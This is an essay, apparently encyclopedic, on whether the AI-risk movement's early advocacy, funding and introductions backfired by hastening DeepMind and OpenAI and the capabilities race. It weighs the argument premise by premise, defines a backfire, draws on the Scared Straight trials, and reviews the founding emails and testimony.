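# Backfire from acting on immature AI risk strategy

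## The argument that AI-risk advocates acted too early

Since about 2000 a loose network of researchers, writers, donors and campaigners has argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a global catastrophe, perhaps human extinction. Members of this network, the AI-risk movement, also helped to bring about DeepMind (now part of Google), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), which now compete to build the technology the movement fears. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) includes the movement's part in the three foundings, "to varying extents", among the ways it may have made things worse, though Schmied thinks it has probably done more good than harm.

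Some people in and around the movement conclude from this history that the early advocates acted before they understood their situation well enough to tell help from harm. They think these efforts backfired, leaving the advocates' own goal worse off than if nobody had acted. They advise putting more effort into working out what to do and, for now, less into doing things. Whether the history supports that advice depends on several separate claims, and people who accept some of them reject others.

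### The movement and its early organisations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the movement's oldest organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in July 2000. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, its stated mission until 2006 was to create a friendly, self-improving AI. Over the next few years it turned to reducing the risk from unfriendly AI, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking attracted a following known as the Rationalists, who gather on the web forum LessWrong.

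The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. His book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, the year public figures such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking began to take an interest in AI risk. The Future of Life Institute also started that year. It held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter on AI in 2015, and its 2023 open letter prompted a series of calls to pause AI development.

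Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell 2017). Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in 2016 and became independent in June 2017. That year it gave $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025).

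Open Philanthropy belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful thing a person can do with money or a career. *A Case for Strategy Research*, by Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, quotes the usual summary of the movement, "figuring out how to do the most good, and then doing it." The complaint about AI is in effect that people acted before they had figured out how to do the most good.

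AI-risk advocacy influenced DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in different ways. *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's co-founders and helped connect the company with the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel's conversations with Sam Altman about DeepMind's progress then contributed to the creation of OpenAI. Anthropic's founders, including siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI around the start of 2021 and gave as one reason their concern with alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend for it.

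### AGI, races, and the difference between study and action

All three companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) notes that people use the term for anything from software that can do the work of most office workers to a computer that can outwit all of humanity, and that the movement means the latter, usually called a superintelligence. Not long ago, few serious people would discuss either AGI or superintelligence. Altman said in an interview reported by Fortune (2025) that in 2014 "people were afraid to talk to me" because he wanted to start an AGI effort.

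A capabilities race is a competition to extend what AI systems can do, in which developers speed up or cut precautions because a rival might get there first. Many observers date the present race from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, after which Microsoft, Google and Anthropic hurried out their own products. People in the field distinguish capabilities work from safety work, which is meant to keep AI systems from doing harm, but the same institutions and often the same people do both. Scott Alexander, a blogger close to the movement, satirized this in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, which imagines a world where Exxon and Greenpeace attend the same parties and Greta Thunberg might get bored and become a coal baron. When he wrote it, two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest developers of capabilities.

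Strategic study is research on how best to reach a high-level goal. Rozendal and colleagues call it strategy research and place it between deciding what to value and deciding how to carry out a plan. If the goal is to reduce existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects, a strategic question would be how to divide effort among the different dangers, given how large and how near each one is. A tactical question would concern one part of the resulting plan. If that part is easing the competition over human-level AI, the question might be how the American and Chinese governments could come to trust each other. Carrying out the plan comes after these tactical decisions.

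Direct action covers founding, funding, lobbying, campaigning and building. Technical safety research mostly counts as direct action too, because any developer can use the methods it produces, including developers whose plans nobody has examined.

People who skip the strategic step still act on a strategy, but one they haven't examined. Rozendal and colleagues give the example of the rule "when something seems important, try to persuade influential people of that", and warn that acting on it can do harm. They do not propose that everyone stop and think, since some things, such as how policymakers react to talk of extinction, are hard to learn without dealing with the people concerned. They also allow that an irreversible move by somebody else may force an early response. The dispute is over how much weight to give strategic work relative to action.

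### The argument in five premises

The argument combines an older idea about research, from Bostrom, with a more recent reading of history. In a passage of *Superintelligence* that Rozendal and colleagues quote, Bostrom recommends strategic analysis above all where people are unsure about the basic features of their situation. He adds that for many key parameters "we are radically uncertain even about their sign", meaning whether their effects are positive or negative. Someone can reasonably push for a delay in AGI without knowing how much good it would do, but not without knowing whether it would do good or harm, because pushing harder could then increase either.

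Landau-Taylor argues, for example, that delaying AGI by five or ten years would put it in the hands of whatever governments exist by then, and that American institutions have been getting worse. An early reply to him, in the LessWrong discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, was that most people who want to buy time want it for technical alignment research, which accumulates whether or not governments improve. So two informed people can disagree about whether a slower timetable helps or harms without disputing any fact about AI. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy and joined OpenAI's board when Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant, has conceded something close to Bostrom's point about his own career. Schmied quotes him as suspecting that his odds of doing good on balance are worse than 51 to 49.

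In his essay, Landau-Taylor recounts how members of the movement funded, inspired and staffed the three laboratories, and he calls the results "a series of own goals". He took part in the Rationalist community from 2012 to about 2016, so part of his account is first-hand. The essay is also a polemic, and his readers on LessWrong treated it as one. Several thought his dismissal of near-term AGI was very weak. A PauseAI organiser attacked his integrity but judged his outline of the movement's history generally accurate.

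Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. Early actions by the AI-risk movement (warnings, introductions, investments, grants, recruitment and research) made AI capabilities arrive sooner than they otherwise would have.
2. That acceleration did net harm, by the standard of the movement's own goal of lowering the risk from AI.
3. The people responsible acted as they did because they lacked strategic knowledge.
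4. Strategic study could have supplied that knowledge in time, and the people who mattered would have heeded it.
5. These cases are a fair guide to the choices that people worried about AI face now.

Therefore strategic study deserves more weight, relative to direct action, than it now gets.

### Why the conclusion needs every premise

If the laboratories would have appeared on much the same schedule without the movement, its members made no difference to the timing, and there is no mistake of this kind to learn from. Links between people are easy to document, but they do not establish what would have happened without them. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj makes the charge as strongly as he can. He points to effective altruists who worked out early how predictably language models improve with scale, which made it far less risky to spend hundreds of millions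 of dollars on training one. He also points to the technique of training models on human feedback, which turned them from imitators of their source text into usable assistants. Still, he grants that perhaps all of it would have happened anyway.

Faster AI development might also have been harmless or even useful, and the critics disagree about this more than about any other premise of the argument. Landau-Taylor says that if he could be persuaded AGI was coming soon, he would want it even sooner, before institutions decay further. He criticizes the movement for defeating its own purposes, which he doesn't share. *What just happened?* (2026), by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes how alignment researchers contributed to capabilities at all three companies, but its author declines to claim with confidence that the acceleration was bad for the world. It is mainly about whether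 people who achieve the opposite of what they intend deserve to be trusted with power. Schmied puts the chance that AI safety work as a whole has been net positive at maybe 60%, and says he holds that figure very loosely. His estimate includes every benefit of the movement, so a person could share it and still believe that the acceleration was a harmful mistake.

Landau-Taylor disagrees with those who infer from the harm that advocates knew too little and needed more research. He says the outcome was entirely predictable. In 2013 he asked two leading Rationalists, one of them then the head of MIRI, why they expected a campaign to raise awareness of AGI to help, when it might inspire people to build it. He reports that both knew the objection and agreed that making matters worse was quite plausible, but neither gave a reason to think the benefits would outweigh the risk. This is one critic's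 memory of private conversations twelve years earlier, and it can be interpreted in more than one way. The leaders may have had the relevant knowledge and gone ahead anyway. Or they may have known of a danger but never tried to estimate its size, in which case they had failed to study the question.

*What just happened?* offers the explanation that people who badly want to make a difference, and who work at companies that reward them for it, can always find an argument that their work is for the best. This has little to do with missing facts, so if it is right, more research would mostly have given them more arguments to choose from. Landau-Taylor proposes repairing institutions in general, arguing that competent governments, universities and companies would cope better with AGI whenever it came.

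Even if ignorance was the cause, the argument also requires that more research could have corrected it. Rozendal and colleagues think further strategic research can turn up considerations large enough to reverse a plan, as earlier work did when it identified AI and engineered pathogens as possible existential risks. A commenter on their essay doubted this. He suspected that many such considerations remain, but that this kind of research had already found nearly all the ones it reliably could. Landau-Taylor also stresses that the movement has no party line and no means of enforcing one. Even if a study had convinced MIRI in 2014, Musk and Altman would have been free to ignore it, and premise 4 requires that the people who founded and financed the companies would have changed course.

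Last, the argument depends on the present resembling the past in the ways that matter. When AGI was so far outside the mainstream that researchers avoided the topic, one introduction or one book could plausibly redirect a great deal of talent and money. That is much less plausible now that large companies and governments are committed, so new warnings may accelerate AI far less than the old cases suggest. Landau-Taylor thinks the lesson still applies. He expects that persuading Washington that AI decides the future will produce military AI programmes, much as persuading software entrepreneurs produced laboratories. One LessWrong commenter was less sure, because soldiers and security officials are more used to thinking about adversaries than Silicon Valley is, and less inclined to move fast and break things.

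The conclusion needs all five premises, so moderate confidence in each is not enough. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33%. These numbers are illustrative, and the premises can be true to different degrees. Even a small acceleration that did little harm would offer some lesson. If a premise failed, the history of the laboratories would add no support to Bostrom's case for strategic analysis, but it would not undermine that case either, because he made it in 2014, before OpenAI and Anthropic existed, and based it on how little anyone knew.

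## What counts as a backfire, and how one can happen

An action backfires if it serves its goal worse than not acting would have. To show that this happened, one has to establish what the action was, what goal its author had, and what would have happened without it. The AI-risk movement's goal is a low chance of catastrophe. If p₁ is the chance of catastrophe given the action and p₀ is the chance without it, the action backfired if p₁ is greater than p₀.

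An action backfires if it makes catastrophe more likely than doing nothing would have. This is hard to settle even in hindsight. A grant that raised the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 11% backfired even if no catastrophe ever came, and a catastrophe would not prove that any particular grant had made it more likely. Money that lowers the risk a little, when another use would have lowered it a lot, is badly spent, but it has not backfired.

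### What is not a backfire

An action that changes nothing has failed but has not backfired. If no engineer, investor or official ever hears of a campaign, p₁ equals p₀ and the campaigners have lost their time and money.

An action that does some harm but more good has not backfired. Suppose a safety technique makes chatbots easier to sell, which brings in investment and raises the risk by one percentage point, but also makes the systems easier to control, which lowers it by three. Critics would be right that the added investment does harm, but the technique still lowers the risk by two points overall.

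Lost gambles are harder to separate from backfires, because they can fit the definition. Take an action with an 80% chance of lowering the risk by two points and a 20% chance of raising it by three. On average it lowers the risk by one point. If the bad result happens, the risk is higher than it would have been without the action, so the action backfired. Yet the decision wasn't a mistake, since someone facing the same odds again should take the same bet. The case for more study rests on mistakes, not on every bad result. People who know how a bet turned out tend to misremember the odds, which makes it harder to tell a mistake from a lost gamble.

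Finally, an action can succeed at a goal that its critics reject. Replying to Schmied's list of ways AI safety work might do harm, Jamie Harris suggested that the future might contain more bad than good, in which case saving humanity would help bring about a bad future. He also suggested that AI might turn out mostly beneficial, in which case safety work would only have delayed it. Either could be a serious objection to the movement, but in the first case the movement would have achieved its aim, and the objection is to the aim itself.

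### Three cases outside the AI laboratories

The best-measured candidate for a backfire comes from crime prevention. In the 1970s, inmates serving life sentences at a New Jersey prison began giving visiting teenagers an aggressive account of prison life to frighten them out of crime. "Scared Straight", a 1979 television documentary about the programme, reported that 16 of 17 delinquents had stayed within the law for three months after their visit. More than 30 jurisdictions copied the idea. The film gave no figures for similar teenagers who had not gone, so it could not show what effect the visits had.

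*Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) reviews nine trials in which researchers assigned young people, at random or nearly so, either to a prison visit or to no programme. The group with no programme provides an estimate of what would have happened without the visit. The trials came from eight American states, were published between 1967 and 1992, and covered 946 young people, almost all male. In the New Jersey trial, 41% of those who attended committed new offences within six months, against 11% of those who did not.

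Seven trials reported how many in each group reoffended. Petrosino and colleagues pooled them and got an odds ratio of 1.72, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.13 to 2.62. The odds of reoffending are the number who reoffended divided by the number who did not. The odds ratio is the visited group's odds divided by the unvisited group's, so a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. If 30 in every 100 reoffended without a visit, a ratio of 1.72 would mean about 42 in every 100 with one. All seven trials found higher odds of reoffending in the visited group, though only two of the results were statistically significant on their own. The New Jersey trial had the most extreme result, but it also had a serious flaw, because three of the eleven agencies that referred boys to it had not assigned them correctly. Without that trial, the ratio drops to 1.47, and the interval, from 1.03 to 2.11, only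 just excludes 1.

A later analysis, *Effects of Awareness Programs on Juvenile Delinquency* (van der Put, Boekhout van Solinge and colleagues, 2021), weakens the finding of harm. It added well-matched studies without random assignment, later follow-ups, and measures such as attitudes and self-reported offences, for a total of 13 studies and 1,536 participants. The average effect on delinquency was -0.019 standard deviations, which is in the harmful direction but practically zero. Petrosino and colleagues are probably the better guide to recorded crime in the months just after a visit, because they relied on random or near-random assignment and official records. Even so, after nine such trials it remains arguable whether these programmes backfired or merely failed to reduce delinquency.

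The visits did improve attitudes towards crime, by 0.46 standard deviations according to van der Put and colleagues. Organisers who judged the programme by what teenagers said about crime would have thought it was working. In an Illinois trial, participants, parents and teachers unanimously supported a programme that had not measurably helped. When a California trial produced bad results, officials ended the evaluation and kept the programme. An AI-risk campaigner who counts how many influential people now take AI seriously could be misled in a similar way, because the count may rise while the risk stays the same or gets worse.

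Opposition to nuclear power is a much weaker case, at least as critics of the movement use it. Landau-Taylor compares the movement's record to environmentalists' opposition to nuclear power, which he says caused coal-burning plants to be built. He offers no figures. For his claim to be true, protesters must have stopped reactors that high costs or weak demand would not have stopped anyway, and utilities must then have built coal plants rather than gas plants or nothing.

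Whether a campaign backfired also depends on what the campaigners wanted. Someone who opposed reactors for the sake of clean air would count extra coal smoke as a defeat, while someone who mainly feared accidents or the spread of nuclear weapons might accept it in return for fewer reactors. The same campaign could have backfired for some of its members and succeeded for others. In the comparison with coal, Landau-Taylor says the anti-nuclear activists got the opposite of what they wanted. Later he objects to what they wanted, criticizing them for "kneecapping beneficial technology over fears that never materialize." That objection would hold even if nobody had built an extra coal plant.

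It is hard to say what the Singularity Institute's goal was. The institute, now called MIRI, writes that when it was founded in 2000 it was trying to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) had already proposed using open-source development to start an AI industry, with a target date of 2010. When a correspondent asked that September whether the institute's purpose was research or the exercise of a belief system, Yudkowsky (2000) replied in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal...* that it was neither: "We're here to build the superintelligence." He added that he and his colleagues had refined their analysis until they knew this course was significantly more promising than any other available.

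They soon changed their minds. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) asked whether such a mind would benefit the world. MIRI says he realised between 2000 and 2003 that aligning it with human values would be a problem, and that the institute then moved most of its research to that problem. MIRI now holds that humanity should "stop AI development altogether" until somebody has solved it.

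If MIRI's goal in 2000 was to speed up AI, then anything it did to bring AI forward was a success, and it later gave up that goal. If its goal was a good future and speed was the means, then its plan pushed in the wrong direction, by its founders' own later judgment. The second reading fits the evidence better. MIRI says it has always aimed at a good long-term future. Organisations like to find continuity in their past, but the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that MIRI's early tax forms gave its mission as friendly AI, which supports the claim.

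So the founders changed their minds about means. The institute's early push would count as a backfire only if it had hastened AI. They dropped the plan quickly, and there is little sign that it had this effect. Stronger candidates come from later years, when members of the movement who already feared AI introduced future AI builders to investors and to one another. The early episode does show how sure capable people can be about a strategy they will soon reverse.

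### Earlier AI, more racing and higher risk

People who say the movement's efforts backfired may mean that the efforts made AI arrive earlier, made developers race harder, or raised the risk of catastrophe. Only the last is a backfire by the movement's own goal, which is to reduce that risk. Earlier AI and harder racing are reasons to expect the risk to rise, but any of the three can happen without the others.

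AI can come earlier without a race, for example if a donor doubles the budget of a leading company with no rival in sight. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) discusses a military version, in which a country that is already utterly superior in conventional weapons rushes to invent the fission bomb long before its enemies could have. He thinks this might be counterproductive, because secrets leak, and the country may only hurry its rivals towards more destructive weapons without lengthening its lead. He suggests that a leader who wants to keep its advantage for as long as possible might advance only as fast as it must to keep an acceptable lead. Similarly, an AI developer can speed up without gaining any safety margin from a longer lead.

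Racing between AI companies can also get worse without speeding up AI progress. Two companies a few weeks apart might each cut safety testing from six months to six weeks to release first. If their research continues at the same pace, AI capabilities advance no faster, but the public gets less carefully tested products.

Risk can rise even if AI development gets no faster and no more competitive. Schmied lists "safety-washing", in which misleading or barely useful safety work gives people a false sense of security. Officials who believe a developer has its systems under control may drop a precaution they would otherwise insist on. Earlier AI might even lower the risk, if Landau-Taylor is right that the institutions that would have to manage it are decaying.

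A single document, such as an email showing that a warning inspired an investor, can be evidence of acceleration or racing. To show that the warning also raised risk, a critic needs a further argument about how useful the lost time would have been.

### Five routes from good intentions to higher risk

A warning can draw people to the thing it warns against. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard, where drawing attention to a potent idea increases risk even though the idea is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has too many possible methods to investigate them all, and experts who discuss one danger at length narrow the search. If a country's defence planners talk mostly about viral attacks, for instance, an enemy may infer that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives or chemicals.

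A warning about AI can also prompt people who aren't enemies, such as founders and investors choosing among many projects, to build it. An argument that superhuman AI could overpower humanity implies that such AI is possible and would be immensely powerful. Some readers will believe this but discount the danger. Others will accept the danger and decide that they should build the AI before someone worse does. Bostrom observes that serious academics avoid topics popular with crackpots, and he counts this as a loss because important subjects go unstudied. But the same reluctance slows work on a dangerous technology, and respectable warnings may remove that reluctance. How much harm the warning does depends on how soon these people would have noticed AI without it.

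Trying to keep an idea quiet can backfire, because clumsy attempts to suppress it suggest that it is valuable. Bostrom cites *Spycatcher*, a book he calls rather dull, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Studying existential risk can also backfire, because someone who has a good idea about it will be tempted to share it. Bostrom allows that thinking about the subject could do more harm than good, though he says one likes to believe that on balance it helps. People who advise studying first therefore also need to consider who will read the results.

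People worried about AI risk can also cause a backfire by starting a rival company with a stronger commitment to safety because they don't trust the present developers. To have any influence, the newcomer has to be good at building AI, so it hires leading researchers, raises money and releases products. The older companies see their lead shrinking and hurry. The companies also learn from each other by copying published methods or hiring away staff, so one company's progress spreads to the rest. Even if the newcomer is more careful than any of them, it may make the field as a whole faster and less careful. The harm is smaller if its founders would otherwise have done the same work for an existing company, and there may be a benefit if it takes the place of a more reckless rival. Landau-Taylor says that when he and others worried about an AI arms race in 2013, they imagined a contest with foreign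 projects on the scale of the Space Race, but the race that followed was between American companies competing for profit.

Money and talent can cause a backfire more directly. A donor who funds a laboratory in the hope of influencing it, or a careers adviser who sends it a gifted graduate to work on safety, can speed up AI by easing a shortage that would have held the laboratory back. A small investment in a company that nobody else will fund can matter more than a large one in a company with many willing investors. Support meant for safety can also end up advancing capabilities, because money given for safety frees other money for capabilities research, and people hired for one kind of work can move to the other.

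Safety research can also improve the product. For example, training on human feedback began partly as a way to make models do what people want. It made possible AI assistants whose revenue and publicity attracted more investment, which paid for larger models. Schmied notes that people now raise the same worry about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and about evaluations, which measure what a model can do. A researcher who finds out why a model fails at a task has learned something about how to make it succeed, and a good test for a dangerous ability gives developers a score to improve. Researchers can cause these effects without ever warning the public about AI risk. Whether this is a backfire depends on how much safer the same research made the systems.

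Lastly, campaigners can provoke opposition. When they press for a restriction, the people whose plans it threatens organise against it. If the issue then becomes attached to one political side, the other side opposes even measures it would once have accepted. Schmied lists this kind of polarisation among the dangers of activism, and quotes Holden Karnofsky on a smaller version, in which a safety researcher annoys the wrong person. Even if this opposition doesn't speed up AI development, it can raise the risk by making a sensible rule impossible to pass when a government needs it.

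Each of these chains is plausible but could be wrong. Petrosino and colleagues at first suspected that the harsher prison presentations provoked teenagers into the behaviour they were meant to deter. Then they noticed that one of the largest harmful effects came from a Michigan trial in which the boys had only toured a reformatory, with no presentation.

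## How DeepMind and OpenAI came to be founded

People with ties to the AI-risk movement helped start DeepMind in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, but the evidence on how much they contributed is uneven. The best evidence is documents from the time, such as emails and company registrations. Participants' later testimony, often given with a reputation or a lawsuit at stake, is weaker, and so are most journalists' histories, because they draw on interviews with the same people. Inferences about causes from the order of events, or from who knew whom, are weaker still.

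An email is good evidence of what its author told one person on one day, but the author may not have believed it.

### DeepMind's founders and first investors

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hagey reports that Yudkowsky inspired Legg. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind, told the magazine Persuasion that Legg and Hassabis met at a lecture on safety. Both accounts are testimony that journalists published some fifteen years after the events.

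Neither story shows that the company needed the movement in order to be founded. Two scientists who both wanted to build AGI could easily have met elsewhere. *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Mallaby's book, describes Hassabis as a man who hopes to surpass Newton and Einstein at understanding reality, which is reason enough to work on AI. The post quotes Mallaby as saying that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", meaning the people who shared Yudkowsky's early enthusiasm for superhuman machines. According to Mallaby, Hassabis did share the assumption that AI would be safest if a single project built it, and he imagined elite scientists working in a secluded research centre, something like the Manhattan Project. So the movement's ideas may well have influenced how DeepMind's founders thought about safety. The claim that these ideas drew the founders into AI in the first place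 is an inference, plausible for Legg and weak for Hassabis.

The movement's part in DeepMind's funding is easier to trace. Landau-Taylor writes that Peter Thiel, a donor to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events and became the company's first investor. The event was the Singularity Summit, the institute's regular conference. Landau-Taylor joined the Rationalists only around 2012, so he must be repeating what others told him. But Hagey also credits Yudkowsky with helping connect the company with Thiel, and Mallaby confirms that Thiel invested in 2010.

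It is harder to say whether DeepMind needed Thiel. According to the LessWrong review, he was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because betting on AGI was so clearly contrarian. By late 2012 he had given up on investing more because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream, though the reviewer finds "too mainstream" a bizarre thing to think in 2012. If Thiel liked DeepMind because hardly anyone else believed in AGI, there were probably few other willing investors in 2010, so an introduction to one was very valuable. But if AGI already looked mainstream to him two years later, a company like DeepMind might have found ordinary investors by about 2013. On that reading, the introduction gave the founders a head start of perhaps two or three years.

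Landau-Taylor goes further and says that DeepMind "relied on the Rationalists for its early funding." Thiel had given money to Yudkowsky's institute, but he fits that description poorly, because the contrarian appeal of AGI has nothing to do with safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, fits much better. Landau-Taylor calls him the most important Rationalist donor and a critical early investor in DeepMind, but doesn't give the sum or date of his investment, without which nobody can judge whether it was critical. Decent testimony supports the introduction and the two investments, but DeepMind's dependence on them is an inference.

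Elon Musk, who ran SpaceX and Tesla, also invested in DeepMind. According to Readly's *The control key* (2023), a magazine account of his early dealings with AI, Musk described the company to Google co-founder Larry Page a few weeks after a conversation with Hassabis. According to the LessWrong review's summary of Mallaby's account, Musk was bragging to Page about his investment, and this may have played an important part in prompting Google to buy DeepMind. Only Musk and Page can know what they said, and the effect on Google is an inference.

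Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Money had become uncomfortably tight at DeepMind, and Hassabis disliked spending time on fundraising. Facebook offered more, but Hassabis turned it down after talking to Mark Zuckerberg, who he thought did not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk also tried to buy the company, allegedly to safeguard it for humanity. Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power, while Musk's ability to raise the money looked questionable without Thiel's support.

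By then two of the richest internet companies in the world wanted DeepMind. Page dismissed Musk's warnings about AI, and Zuckerberg later called them hysterical, so fear of catastrophe can hardly explain their interest. Any help the movement gave DeepMind came in the company's first three or four years, when it was small and few investors took its subject seriously.

### Musk's fear of Google

OpenAI grew partly out of a quarrel between Musk and Page. The two were old friends, and Musk often brought up the dangers of AI in late-night talks at Page's home in Palo Alto. Readly recounts an argument at Musk's birthday party in 2013. Musk said that without safeguards, AI systems might replace humans and make the species irrelevant or extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people in intelligence or even consciousness, since that would just be the next stage of evolution.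 Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light, which Page found sentimental. Page's company, Google, bought DeepMind the following year.

Musk told the story again under oath in 2026, when his suit against OpenAI came to trial. Robertson (2026) reports that he told the jury, "OpenAI exists because Larry Page called me a species-ist." (A speciesist gives unfair preference to his own species.) Musk had an interest in telling it this way, because it makes OpenAI a safety project that Altman later led away from that purpose. But Readly's account appeared in 2023, before Musk sued, so Musk did not invent the quarrel for the court.

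Critics of the movement also care where Musk's fear came from. Landau-Taylor says that Yudkowsky's arguments about the power and possibility of machine intelligence explicitly inspired OpenAI's founding team. In Musk's case the dates complicate that claim, because he had been arguing with Page about extinction since at least 2013, before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014. Leaf (2017) recounts in *Elon Musk Fears A.I* that he told an MIT audience that year that AI might be humanity's "biggest existential threat", and compared developing it to summoning a demon.

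Bostrom may have strengthened Musk's fear, or made it more respectable to voice, but he didn't start it. Judging by the order of events in Readly's account, Musk may have got it from Hassabis. If so, the movement influenced Musk indirectly, through the founders of a company it had helped to finance. This is also an inference, since Yudkowsky's essays had been online for years by then and Musk could have come across the arguments in other ways.

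There is better evidence for Sam Altman, who then ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in new companies. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended Bostrom's book. He had therefore met the movement's arguments and taken them seriously three months before he proposed OpenAI to Musk. In 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The tweet supports Landau-Taylor's claim more directly than any other evidence, but it is testimony from an interested party. Altman was also teasing a fierce critic of his company, and he added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. Hagey's account of how the movement's influence reached Altman through Thiel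 also rests on testimony.

Landau-Taylor says the more immediate inspiration was the Future of Life Institute's meeting in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Musk and Ilya Sutskever, a leading AI researcher then at Google, signed an open letter there on the importance of AI safety, and both were among OpenAI's founders that December. The signatures are public, but the claim that the meeting led to OpenAI is inferred from the order of events. In testimony reported by Robertson, Musk instead cited Page and the "many dinners with many people", including Altman, at which he discussed AI safety in 2015. Mallaby told Persuasion that Musk and Altman's early discussions were all about safety, and about being safer than DeepMind. The meeting probably helped by putting worried people in touch with leading researchers, but by then Musk already feared Google and had tried to buy an AI company.

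### What the founders wrote in 2015 and 2016

The main written evidence on OpenAI's founding is *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails released through Musk's lawsuit or on OpenAI's blog. Two hostile parties and their lawyers chose much of what became public, and parts are redacted. The emails are solid evidence for what they contain, but the absence of something from them means little, because the founders also talked by phone and over dinner.

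On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first." He asked whether YC should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought it could recruit many of the top fifty or so researchers, and he wanted a nonprofit to hold the technology for the world while the staff earned what successful startups pay. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

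Altman's whole strategic case for OpenAI took up about three sentences, and part of it does not follow. Even if nobody could have stopped AI, a new laboratory could still have made it arrive sooner or made Google hurry. Neither Altman nor Musk considers this in the published emails from 2015, though they may have discussed it elsewhere. Altman may also have put the argument in terms of Google to appeal to Musk. None of those emails mentions Yudkowsky, Bostrom or the Puerto Rico meeting.

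A month later Altman sent a plan. The mission was to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he described as the distributed version of the future that seemed safest. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". The project would start with seven to ten people, and a foundation would own its technology. Altman proposed five governors: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funded Open Philanthropy. The five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when that wasn't obvious. Altman also suggested releasing a letter about regulation only once the laboratory was under way, when he expected more people to support it. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

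By November the proposed board had changed to Altman, Musk and Sutskever, with two outsiders to join later. Altman promised bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise humanity's safety. This was a real safeguard on paper, but it applied to release and did not limit how fast the laboratory worked. Greg Brockman, an engineer and co-founder, had drafted an announcement that mentioned $100 million. Musk told him they needed a much bigger number to avoid "sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. He suggested announcing a $1 billion commitment and said he would cover whatever other donors did not.

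OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015. That morning Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone on the new team a massive counteroffer, and he asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The day after the launch, according to Brockman, the company gave everyone on the founding team an extra $100,000 and asked each of them to personally promise to ignore all counteroffers. Musk wrote to Brockman in February 2016 that OpenAI must hire the best people in the world or DeepMind would beat it, and that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

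These emails are clear evidence of racing, which began on launch day. They are also evidence that OpenAI joined a bidding war rather than starting one. Brockman reported that one recruit had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory, and that Google was paying $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock to another researcher whom OpenAI wanted. The large companies would have kept competing for these people without OpenAI, though with one fewer bidder.

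In the same month, Musk estimated that DeepMind's chance of creating a true "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He added that it is far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. That rule is sensible for a company that wants to win but bad for people who want to avoid a race, because two sides that overrate each other will both hurry. Musk did overrate his rival. DeepMind did not build AGI in that time, and around 2019, according to the LessWrong review, it underestimated how much AI improves with scale and fell behind for a while.

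The founders gave much the same reasons in public as in private, which makes those reasons more credible. In an interview quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open?*, Altman said he expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence, but that everyone would be able to use it "instead of useable by, say, just Google." When the interviewer asked whether that would empower a villain, Musk said he and his colleagues had debated this quite a bit. In April 2016 he told an aide that it was wise to approach AI with caution and make sure no one company or person controlled it, and that this was why he and the others had created OpenAI.

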